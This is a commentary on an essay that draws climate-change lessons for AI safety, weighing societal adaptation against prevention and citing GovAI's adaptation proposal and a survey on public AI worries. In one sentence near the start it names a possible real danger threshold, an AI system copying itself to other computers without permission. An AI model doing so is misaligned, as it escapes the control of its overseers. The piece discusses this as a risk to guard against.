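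*Notes from the other existential risk*, an August 2026 essay by a writer who has spent most of their career on climate change, offers people in AI safety five lessons. One is that the 1.5°C warming target came to seem like a cliff edge, so campaigners had to explain themselves when 2024 became the first full year above it. The essay describes a similar fixation on the date when AI will match human abilities. But each tenth of a degree does a bit more damage than the last, while some AI dangers could depend on a real threshold, such as a system's ability to copy itself to other computers without permission.

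The essay also claims that years of doomsday messages produced denial and helplessness. The evidence for this is weaker than the essay suggests, since even the 63-country experiment on climate messages tested only one gloomy text. The essay has better support in a survey it cites by Anthropic. After more than three years of prominent extinction warnings, 64 per cent of people named job losses as a worry, while only 27 per cent named rogue AI.

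The essay's most relevant lesson for displacement is that climate campaigners were wrong to treat adaptation as surrender. It raises the possibility that people in AI safety are similarly reluctant to discuss adaptation, but gives no example of anyone suppressing the subject. Any such reluctance is not universal, since Britain's institute, which works on severe risks, has set up a Societal Resilience team to monitor how people use advanced AI and propose protections.

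The essay draws on *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 proposal from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The proposal argues that controlling which systems companies build becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and also blocks useful applications. It therefore recommends that society prepare to avoid, withstand and repair harm from systems that do get built. For example, a bank could train its staff to expect cloned voices, whether or not anyone restricts voice-cloning software.

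The essay accepts this argument because the number of developers is growing, but later calls AI more tractable than climate change because only a handful of companies matter. Both claims may be true at different times, since a few companies build the most advanced models and many others catch up later. Adaptation would then be most useful against abilities that have already spread, and prevention against those that only the leading companies have.

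The comparison fails for extinction because nobody could adapt afterward, whereas even very severe warming would probably leave survivors who could. Adaptation can lower the chance of extinction, for instance by making power grids or laboratories harder to break into, but anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone has a better reason to put prevention first than climate campaigners had.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made a related case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to improve quickly but think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, an argument that resembles the case for climate adaptation.

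The causes of neglect may be different, however. A government that secures its own hospitals against AI-assisted hackers protects its own voters, unlike one that pays for flood walls abroad. Competition for money may also be weaker than between climate mitigation and adaptation, which share one international finance goal. AI companies fund much of the research on making their own models safe, and if they stopped, they would be unlikely to spend that money on hospital computers instead. Competition for skilled people is more likely, because an engineer who could protect a hospital might also be able to test a new model for dangerous abilities.
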